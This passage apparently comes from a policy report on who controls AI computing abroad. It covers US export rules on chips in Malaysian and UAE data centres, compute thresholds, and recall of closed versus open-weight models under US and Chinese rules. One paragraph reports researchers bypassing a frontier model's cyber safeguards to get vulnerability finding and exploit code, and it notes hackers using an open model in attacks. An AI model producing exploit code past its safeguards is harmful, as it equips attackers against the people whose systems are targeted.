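Trade law leaves more room for conduct rules. A requirement that every chatbot refuse certain questions does not force anyone to hand over or adopt a technology, though Malaysia would have to apply it equally to American services. Malaysia also promised to apply its laws to American cloud and social media providers transparently and without discrimination, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity*. USTR's *The United States and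 Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* adds that Malaysia will not make American platforms and online service providers pay into a domestic fund.

None of this binds Malaysia yet. The agreement takes effect only after both sides confirm they have completed their legal procedures. It had not been ratified in late November 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*. In February the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that gave Malaysia its main reason to sign. Johari, the trade minister, called the agreement "null and void" in March, Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) reported. By July he was promising to assess it and discuss it with members of parliament before a decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification,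 says Johari* (2026).

### How much the law restrains governments

WTO rulings once changed policy, though slowly. Ontario dropped its local-content rule for large projects and substantially lowered it for small ones by June 2014, according to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits. That was more than two and a half years after the WTO set up the first panel. An AI chip may be near the end of its useful life by the time a case that long ends.

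A government that loses a WTO case can now block the ruling by appealing it, because the Appellate Body has been unable to function since 2019. The United States has prevented new appointments to the body for years, and in September 2026 it blocked the selection process for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. After losing the tax-credit case, the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and this stopped the WTO from adopting the ruling, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. The energy lawyer Anatole Boute calls this appealing "into the void" in pv magazine's *WTO finds US clean energy tax credits violate trade rules* (2026).

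Some WTO members, including the EU and China, have agreed to settle appeals between themselves by arbitration. The United States has not, so this arrangement would not help with an American complaint about Chinese chip rules. Governments still bring cases. China, for example, has asked for a panel on India's tariffs on information-technology goods and its incentives for domestic solar products, according to the WTO's *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods measures*.

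The United States increasingly relies on tariffs imposed under its own law. In December 2025 American officials concluded that China had used unfair tactics to dominate the semiconductor industry, and scheduled tariffs for June 2027, according to Oman Observer's *US slams China policies on chips but will delay tariffs to 2027* (2025). They acted under Section 301 of an American trade law, which does not require a WTO ruling.

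American officials also treat cloud sovereignty as a trade problem. *The Global Battle for Data Control* (Geist, 2026) reviews the 2026 American report on foreign trade barriers and finds new sections on Canada's sovereign cloud plan, Japan's subsidies for sovereign AI clouds and South Korea's limits on foreign cloud providers. The term "sovereign cloud" did not appear in the previous year's report. Geist, a Canadian law professor, objects that the report puts security measures and protectionism in the same category and never mentions the CLOUD Act, which prompted many of the measures. American businesses make complaints like the report's about the EU's plans, as in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (Heiber, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The trade barriers report lists American grievances and is not a legal finding, but it can shape negotiations. It cites as a success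 El Salvador's decision to allow cloud storage of credit histories, made after American pressure in trade talks.

Malaysia faces this kind of pressure now. On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed an additional tariff of 18% on Malaysian goods under Section 301. It is considering up to 25% if it is not satisfied with the continuing talks and Malaysia's commitments under the unratified agreement, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*. USTR expects to set the final rate in the first quarter of 2027, so Malaysia has reason to honour its promises to American cloud companies before they become binding.

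## How chip-supplying states limit the host

Trade agreements limit what a host state may demand, and American export law also limits what an operator can agree to, because its conditions still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. A host that relies on Nvidia hardware can add terms of its own, but if it permits a use that the United States forbids, its operators may not get their next delivery.

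### How the conditions stay with the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, controls exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of chips. Shipping a chip from the United States to Malaysia is an export, sending it on from Malaysia to Indonesia is a re-export, and changing its user or use within Malaysia is an in-country transfer. The controls still apply when the chip is built into a foreign-made server.

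Under the interim rule that BIS announced on 16 November 2026, a change in how chips are used can count as a transfer even if nobody moves them. For example, an operator in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the country's data centres, might install chips for a local bank and later rent them to a large Chinese customer. BIS treats that change as a transfer that needs its authorisation, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers that ship without a licence must now warn buyers about this. The duty to obtain authorisation falls on whoever holds the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

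The rule closes a gap that Chinese companies had used for years. Since 2023 BIS has required a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that this covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to the law-firm note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). But a Chinese company could apparently still rent time on somebody else's chips in Malaysia. BIS had advised that a cloud provider ships nothing to its customer, so selling computing power was not an export.

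BIS now says the 2023 wording always covered chips installed abroad mainly for a Chinese tenant, and it encourages companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. In the agency's view, a rental contract that a host government approved in 2024 could therefore have been a violation from the day it began. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares this to learning that a new toaster had been on the counter all along.

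BIS may not have the power to do all this. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, and that Congress has not passed it. A court might eventually side with an operator that challenged the rule, but the operator would have to keep buying chips in the meantime.

### Twelve million TPP

A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them, so a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary is covered.

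Total processing performance, or TPP, measures a chip's peak speed. It is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 494.75 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.

A data centre can provide Chinese companies with 757 H100s, at a TPP of 15,832 each, without reaching the limit of 12,000,000. Providing 758 would exceed it by 656. National Law Review's toaster article gives the equivalent for other hardware.

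| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Because the limit is fixed in TPP, it takes fewer chips to reach it with each new generation. The limit is less than half of what President Biden's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let each customer receive in a year without a licence. On the earlier estimates of site power per chip, 758 H100s draw about 0.5 to 1.4 megawatts. Malaysia's 117 data-centre projects have an average maximum demand of about 200 megawatts, so a cluster above the limit could account for less than 1% of a typical site's maximum demand.

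Only the computing power that restricted companies receive counts towards the limit. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese laboratory and the rest to European banks. Some law firms write of access for "companies" and others of access for "a company", so it is uncertain whether an operator with five Chinese customers must add their computing power together, though a cautious operator would do so.

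Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips among several sites. BIS counts data centres together if their networks let them share work as a single pool. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Singapore, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP and stays below the limit. If the sites share the customer's workload, the total is about 12.7 million and the supplier needs a licence.

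A licence can be required even below the 12 million TPP limit. Under BIS's reading of the 2023 requirement, one is needed when a restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A site with 100 H100s, far below the limit, would fall under this requirement if it rented 60 of them to a Chinese firm.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule's limit can also cover computing power rented by a company outside the restricted countries if that company trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A Thai start-up that rented 800 H100s to build a model for a Chinese retailer could trigger the requirement, even if no Chinese company accessed the chips.

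An exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as the software that chooses the next video in a social media feed. It does not cover anything that generates text, images or code. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to a contradiction, because BIS's introduction to the rule suggests that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

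The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. As written, it stops a Chinese company from renting a large cluster in Malaysia without a licence, but not from renting an identical one in Texas.

### Customer checks and the 90 days

Chip sellers must collect the results of the data centre's own customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. The checks must establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. If a data centre cannot or will not provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

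This limits what a host can promise its customers. Neither an operator's promise of confidentiality nor a government ban on passing customer records to a foreign supplier would protect customers for long, because an operator that withheld the records would have trouble buying chips. A host that wanted its data centres to serve all nationalities equally would have the same problem.

An operator that already provides "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence to continue within 90 days of the rule taking effect on 19 November 2026, which is by 17 February 2027. BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose, though the term appears to mean the 12 million limit. BIS will decide applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that operators without a licence face "future export restrictions", but it is unclear what happens to an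 operator whose application is still pending when the period ends.

The threat of future restrictions matters most to an operator that is about to buy chips. In the earlier hypothetical data centre example, the host's bargaining power was weakest at the end of year four, when the old chips were due for replacement, which is also when a chip supplier's power is greatest. An operator with three-year-old chips and no plans to replace them has much less to lose by ignoring Washington, unless it also has business in the United States.

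### Licences for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence for any advanced AI chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever its use. BIS considers the risk of smuggling through these countries higher than normal, and it can add other countries to the list. When deciding on a licence, it weighs how well the country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS, so a Malaysian company's application depends partly on its government's behaviour. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department could also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and trade blacklisting.

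Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the supplier reports each month what it shipped, to whom and in what quantity. The limit on serving restricted companies still applies to them. Amazon can thus bring chips into Johor without waiting for BIS approval, while a Malaysian-owned cloud company there has to apply for a licence.

The exemption works against any host that wants to favour domestic operators. If Malaysia copied the stricter European assurance levels and reserved sensitive public work for locally owned operators, the companies that qualified would need American licences, while the American-owned operators it excluded could get chips more easily.

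Another part of the rule affects hosts that hope to design their own accelerators. Factories that make or package certain advanced chips now need a licence to ship them anywhere if the designer lacks approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight notes that designers from many countries, including Israel, cannot become authorised and must already hold approval to avoid disruption. Malaysian designers are in the same position, so a Malaysian start-up with a competitive design might need Washington's agreement before it could receive its own chips from a Taiwanese factory.

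### Malaysia tells its operators to comply

Johari, the Malaysian trade minister, responded on 18 November, two days after the announcement. He said that data centres should comply with the American rules and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He told reporters that operators unwilling to comply should not operate in Malaysia. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

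Malaysia also applied an American blacklist to its data centres. On 24 November Washington listed Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six related entities over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The week before, Malaysia was still investigating Megaspeed's local unit, and Johari had complained that he had seen no evidence of illegal re-exports and could not "simply accuse" tenants. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

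The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that Malaysia's Port Klang Free Zone offered land to Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed affiliate, on terms that banned the export of chips without official approval. Speedmatrix let the offer lapse in early November. The host used its control over land to support the supplier state's chip controls.

Malaysia had reasons to give way quickly. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit of approved investment compared with about 38 billion from China. Malaysia was also negotiating over American tariffs, and its operators would have faced the threat to their chip supply whatever their government said. It is still asking Washington whether the rule covers services that data centres provide to third parties.

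### What the rule may cost Malaysia

CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated on 19 November that economic growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, which assumes a six-month disruption to data-centre operations and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction. Morgan Stanley expects a loss of about 0.2 points in both 2027 and 2028 in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Sees Asean Stock Opportunity Despite US Chip Curb* (2026). CIMB's worst case for 2027 is roughly the same as Morgan Stanley's estimate for each year, which suggests that CIMB's case is not very severe.

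It may also assume too few postponements. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, speaking anonymously and without published figures, told The Straits Times that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-east Asia might never be built because operators had reserved much of it for Chinese clients. Still, a banker in Kuala Lumpur said his institution had already put new deals on hold, and the operator AirTrunk postponed plans to raise 1.5 billion US dollars through a property trust in Singapore.

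The estimates vary because nobody has published how much Malaysian computing power Chinese companies use. The central bank's governor said that Chinese companies made up 13% of the country's roughly 120 data-centre companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia says growth stronger than expected but AI risks loom* (2026). Industry and government sources told the newspaper that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, alone leased about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor. Both figures could be true, since the governor was counting companies and the sources were estimating capacity.

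Some of ByteDance's capacity may fall outside the chip rule. A source familiar with the operator DayOne said that TikTok used DayOne's sites for ordinary processors, which the rule does not cover, and accounted for less than 40% of DayOne's bookings. TikTok's recommendation systems might also qualify for the exception.

Other tenants may fill part of the gap. Malaysia has secured electricity for 12.3 gigawatts of planned data centres, and analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand for it from American cloud companies that struggle to build at home. Morgan Stanley expects American companies to move about 20 gigawatts of computing demand to Asia by 2030. DBS Group Research found that companies headquartered in the United States accounted for about 30% of the 8.4 gigawatts in Malaysian power agreements by June 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. If the analysts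 are right, Malaysia will keep most of its industry but have a narrower choice of tenants, and more of the operators will be subject to American law.

### The Gulf's terms

The United Arab Emirates obtained better terms in July 2026, when BIS moved it to a group of countries with easier access to American technology (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent diversion. Advanced AI chips still need a licence unless the recipient and all the end users are on an approved list. The November rule kept this arrangement and added a presumption that BIS will approve licences for most other shipments to the country.

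| Who receives the chips | In Malaysia | In the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | No licence, monthly reports | No licence if listed |
| Host government's own agencies | Licence, case by case | No licence |
| Host's state-owned companies | Licence, case by case | Licence, approval presumed |
| G42 and Core42 | – | No licence until 6 April 2027 |

The list names eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Their UAE subsidiaries are also approved. State-owned Emirati companies are not approved as a class, so Microsoft can receive chips in Abu Dhabi more easily than a state-owned company can.

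G42, the UAE's main AI group, and Core42, its cloud business, received approval for 270 days. To stay on the list after that, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) gives the expiry date as 6 April 2027. BIS would judge an application on American security interests and the company's compliance record. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but a favourable policy applies to its licence applications.

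The UAE can obtain chips quickly and in large numbers, but even after approval, Washington restricts which customers Emirati operators can serve. The listed companies remain subject to the limit on serving restricted countries, so G42 would still need authorisation to rent 758 H100s to a Chinese company.

Under the AI framework that the UAE and the United States agreed in May 2025, the UAE also committed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home with American chips. A host normally uses a scarce local site to attract foreign capital, but the UAE supplied the site and the power and also agreed to send capital to the supplier state.

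Saudi Arabia has had to rely more on individual approvals. It remains in the country group that the UAE left, so it still needs a licence for advanced chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each allowance is nearly twice the 18,000 GB300s in the Saudi deal of May 2025 and, at 54,000 TPP a chip, equals about 119,000 H100s in processing performance. Actual deliveries may be lower.

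### American and Chinese packages

The US government also wants to sell hosts the technology that runs on the chips. On 23 July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages for foreign buyers, each covering hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications. The government can support these packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

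The hardware must have at least 51% American content, and the package may not include Chinese technology. The models must come from American-owned companies, even if their weights are open. A ministry that bought a package could not get Alibaba's Qwen as the package's model, although anyone can download Qwen for free. This ownership condition resembles South Korea's provenance rule, except that the supplier's government sets it and the host accepts it in return for financing.

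The program's conditions apply only to buyers that want the package. The November rule is harder to avoid, but it limits the computing power that operators provide to Chinese companies, not which models operators run. A Malaysian company that downloads Qwen and runs it for Malaysian users would not ordinarily trigger it. BIS also used the rule to rescind the Biden-era controls on exporting model weights.

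China is the obvious alternative supplier. A host could, in principle, build a data centre without Nvidia by buying Huawei's accelerators and CANN software and running Chinese open-weight models. But Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand, so every system Huawei exports leaves one fewer for Chinese laboratories. Huawei's machines also use much more energy than Nvidia's newest machines for the same work, which matters less in the Gulf than in a country short of power.

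Using Chinese chips does not necessarily free the host from American law either. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A government might ignore the warning, but its banks and telecoms companies would have to consider the risk to their American business. China has been more useful to South-east Asian hosts as a tenant than as a chip supplier, and the November rule targets its role as a tenant.

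### How much choice the host keeps

Malaysia's experience suggests that a supplier state can replace the host's choices with its own. Washington decided how much computing power Malaysian data centres could rent to Chinese companies, and Malaysian ministers told operators to obey before they had a full explanation of the rule. But the UAE's experience suggests that hosts with electricity, land and capital can still win good terms. It gained approved status for its government and two of its companies, and a presumption that most other applications would succeed.

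The two governments were bargaining over different things. The UAE won more chips and faster approvals, but not the right to rent large clusters to Chinese companies on its own authority, which no other host has won either. Malaysia may still attract plenty of investment. A host's assets seem to bring it a larger and quicker supply of chips, and perhaps a place on the list for its own companies, while the supplier keeps its veto over customers.

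The terms can also change at short notice. The UAE's privileges depend on American regulations that BIS can amend, and G42 and Core42 will lose theirs in April unless they renew them. A host's concessions last longer, since it cannot easily recover money invested in American data centres or move a power station built for an American tenant.

Host countries might benefit from acting together. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, has urged South-east Asian countries to coordinate their response and approach Washington jointly. The five countries that now need licences, including Brazil, have about 7% to 9% of the world's operational data-centre capacity, by DBS's estimate, and that is enough to matter to American cloud companies. But those companies have little reason to press Washington on the hosts' behalf, because they are exempt from the new country licence and can expand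 into space that Chinese tenants give up.

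## Who controls an open-weight model once it is hosted abroad

American export rules still apply to chips in a foreign data centre, but the developer of the model running on them may be based in another country. How much control the developer's home government has over the model depends mostly on whether the developer has published the weights. If the weights are private, the government can shut the model down everywhere with one order to the developer. Once they are published, it can influence later versions but has almost no control over copies already abroad.

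### Switching off a closed model

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

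Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the directive took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The directive did not require a worldwide shutdown, and Anthropic left its other models running. Customers who bought access to the two models through a cloud company also lost it. Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. A German company using Fable 5 through an Amazon site in Frankfurt would therefore have lost access at the same time as a company in Virginia, and the German government had no say in the decision.

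Germany could hardly have kept the model running by seizing the machines. If an operator encrypts the weights and keeps the keys in another country, the seized disks are useless. If it does not, the authorities have a working copy but must still find someone willing to break American law by running it.

The National Law Review (2026) describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It also warns that the controls can apply to people who don't log in to a chatbot. If a company's sales platform sends requests to the model on behalf of a foreign employee, that may count as an export even if the employee works in Ohio.

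The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, replied that every weaker model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory known for its open-weight releases. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problems, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But if Anthropic was right about Kimi, the order took this ability away from paying customers while anyone using the Chinese model still had it.

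According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 on 26 June for what its letter called "certain trusted partners". American organisations regained access first. Foreign partners were still waiting on 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

In return for the US lifting export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic had to agree to search for security risks and deal with them, tell officials about malicious activity, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless coding requests than before. Users in other countries regained access to a slightly different service,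 on terms their own governments had not negotiated.

The shutdown cut off American customers as well as foreigners. Some press accounts attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear that foreign rivals would gain ground, though officials did not give that as the reason. Dean Ball, a former White House official, told users to expect to have to prove their citizenship. If AI companies build such checks, a government could cut off foreigners without cutting off its own citizens, so it would have less reason to hesitate. Washington also sought restrictions before release, asking OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

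### Why nobody can recall published weights

A downloaded open-weight model runs without its maker, so there is no access to revoke. Each holder has a complete copy and can make more. To recall the model, the home state would have to find every holder and persuade each one to delete the files, although most are outside its jurisdiction.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, pointed out in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* in the summer of 2026 that nobody can limit the use of released weights on someone else's server. Reuters had reported that China's Commerce Ministry was meeting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. Companies might take old models off their main download pages as a formality, but copies would remain online. Two of Reuters' sources said the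 limits might apply only to future models, which are the only ones a ministry could effectively restrict.

Developers cannot take back open weights once they release them, which protects harmful users as well as legitimate ones. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, in October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Washington was able to have Fable 5 withdrawn while Anthropic repaired its safeguards, but neither DeepSeek nor Beijing can withdraw weights that the attackers already hold.

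### What the home state still decides

The home state keeps its authority over the company, and therefore over the next model. It can tell the company to remove an ability before release or to withhold the weights. Chinese companies did both in November 2026, although it is hard to tell how much the government had to do with it. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson link these changes to a government proposal to ban exports of AI tools for cyberattacks. But the companies also had their own reasons. Tencent's chief scientist said models were approaching the point where they could do real harm, and Alibaba had already kept one top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

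Technical support is another form of influence. Large models are hard to run efficiently, and foreign operators may want help from the engineers who built them. Chinese law treats technical services as one way of exporting technology, as the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains. If China restricted exports of the methods that make a model run fast, an engineer who taught them to an operator in Mumbai could need a licence, even if the model's weights were already public.

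The home state has less power over the licences of existing copies than over those of future releases. An open-weight model's licence sets out what users may do, and some licences restrict modifying or redistributing the model. A government could press a company to attach stricter terms to its next release. If the company tried to withdraw the licence for an old one, the files would still work, and the company would normally have to sue an Indian operator in an Indian court, which would decide whether the withdrawal was valid in India. Such a lawsuit is a real risk for a bank with a legal department and shareholders, but a small one for a ministry whose government wants the model to keep running.

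### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring licences to export some AI models. Their Announcement No. 48 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. Companies would be barred from exporting six of the AI technologies and would need a licence to export the other 17.

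The entry that matters most for hosting covers a large model's core technology, including its weights, intermediate versions saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for faster training and inference. A model that met any one of three thresholds would need a licence, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). ChinaTalk (2026) estimated how many models each threshold would cover.

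| Threshold | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ calculations in training | No released model | Understates models that use only part of their network at a time |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | A laboratory can build a model just below the line |
| World top ten in certain capabilities | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking body |

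The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the first threshold. Counting parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, catches more Chinese models because Chinese laboratories are short of chips. They often use mixture-of-experts designs, in which a very large model uses only a small part of itself for each word. This saves computing power but leaves the parameter count high. No DeepSeek model had reached two trillion parameters by October, though ChinaTalk expected the next release to reach that number.

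The third threshold is the vaguest. Rankings could cover overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests a model receives worldwide. A cheap model of average ability could qualify just because many people used it. Officials would have wide discretion, and a company could not always know in advance whether its model was covered.

Under a separate rule, companies could not export a large model that they trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category, and then offered as a service. If they used "important data", a lower category, they would need a licence, unless the data were lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the company met several safety conditions. The model could need a licence even if a foreign customer received only the weights and never saw the data.

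### What counts as taking a model abroad

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, so an operator in India that downloaded a Qwen model last year would need no approval from Beijing. In answers to reporters, the Commerce Ministry explained how it would treat models that reach foreign users in other ways. The table applies these answers to a model above one of the thresholds and adds what the host state would still control under each route.

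| Route to foreign users | Chinese treatment under the draft | What the host state can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Website, app or programming interface run from China | Not a controlled export | The network connection and any local reseller |
| Weights handed to a foreign operator | Licence needed | A complete copy held by that operator |
| Weights in the Chinese provider's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, possibly automatic | The building, staff and machines of a Chinese company |
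| A lightweight version on a phone or laptop | Not a controlled export | The devices and the companies that sell them |
| New open release | Licence needed, possibly automatic | Any copy that a local operator downloads |

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A customer who sends a question to a server in Shanghai gets an answer but no technology. If the provider installs the same model in Johor, the weights leave China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this can count as an export even when the provider keeps the intellectual property and operates the machines itself.

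Automatic licensing is the main concession to open-weight developers. The ministry says such exports would essentially proceed as soon as the company filed the paperwork. New open releases would remain possible, but a laboratory would have to go through a government system before publishing a covered model, and officials could later slow the process without changing the law. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thought the practical meaning of the promise was unclear. Because the draft exempts whatever is already public, ChinaTalk sees a reason for laboratories to publish large models before the rules become final. Early releases would put more weights permanently out of Beijing's reach.

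### A model tied to its maker's data centres

The concession for a provider's own cloud abroad could encourage Chinese laboratories to host their models themselves instead of giving the weights to foreign operators. Suppose a Chinese laboratory builds a three-trillion-parameter model and decides not to publish it, and an Indian bank wants to use the model without sending its customers' data to China. The laboratory could give the weights to an Indian operator, but that would require an ordinary export licence, which the ministry could delay or refuse. It might receive a licence automatically if it ran the model in its own data centre in Mumbai.

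Most laboratories would prefer the second route if they could afford it. The bank's data would stay in India and Indian inspectors could enter the building, but the weights would remain with a company that takes orders from Beijing. If China ordered that company to shut the model down, the bank would be in the same position as Anthropic's customers on 12 June. The ministry calls the arrangement's risk "relatively controllable", referring to China's control.

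India could insist that an Indian company hold a copy. The laboratory would then need the ordinary licence, so India's condition would work only if Beijing agreed. A host would have a better chance with a model that China wanted widely used than with one it regarded as a strategic asset. The ministry also promised easier exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for joint capacity-building and technology sharing, so membership might help.

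This route also conflicts with other states' rules. The lowest assurance level in the EU's proposed cloud act would probably exclude Chinese-owned operators, so European public bodies could not use a model available only in its maker's own data centre. A Chinese company would also need an American licence to equip the data centre with Nvidia chips, as The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) shows. Huawei's chips are the alternative but are scarce.

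The ministry has not defined a provider's "own" cloud. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) interprets this as infrastructure that the Chinese provider owns. Under that interpretation, a laboratory that rented servers from Amazon in Mumbai would not qualify. If officials also accepted rented machines that the laboratory operated itself, Chinese companies would face less pressure from the clause to build abroad but would still control the weights.

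### What has taken effect

The consultation closed on 15 November 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December, so neither the licence requirement nor the promised exceptions were binding by then.

A temporary duty to register began on 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The duty also covers deals that were already under way on that date. The form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open releases. Registration shows officials who is receiving which technology before they settle the final rules, but it does not give the ministry a veto.

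*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual". Two quick registrations, announced by state media while the industry was worried, are modest evidence of how officials will treat a model they consider sensitive. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is showing it can cut off the flow of open models, but is not doing so.

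### What India gained by hosting DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became a worldwide success, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would host the Chinese company's models on Indian servers in response to privacy concerns. DeepSeek's own app sends users' messages to China, whereas a copy of the model hosted in India can answer them without sending them abroad.

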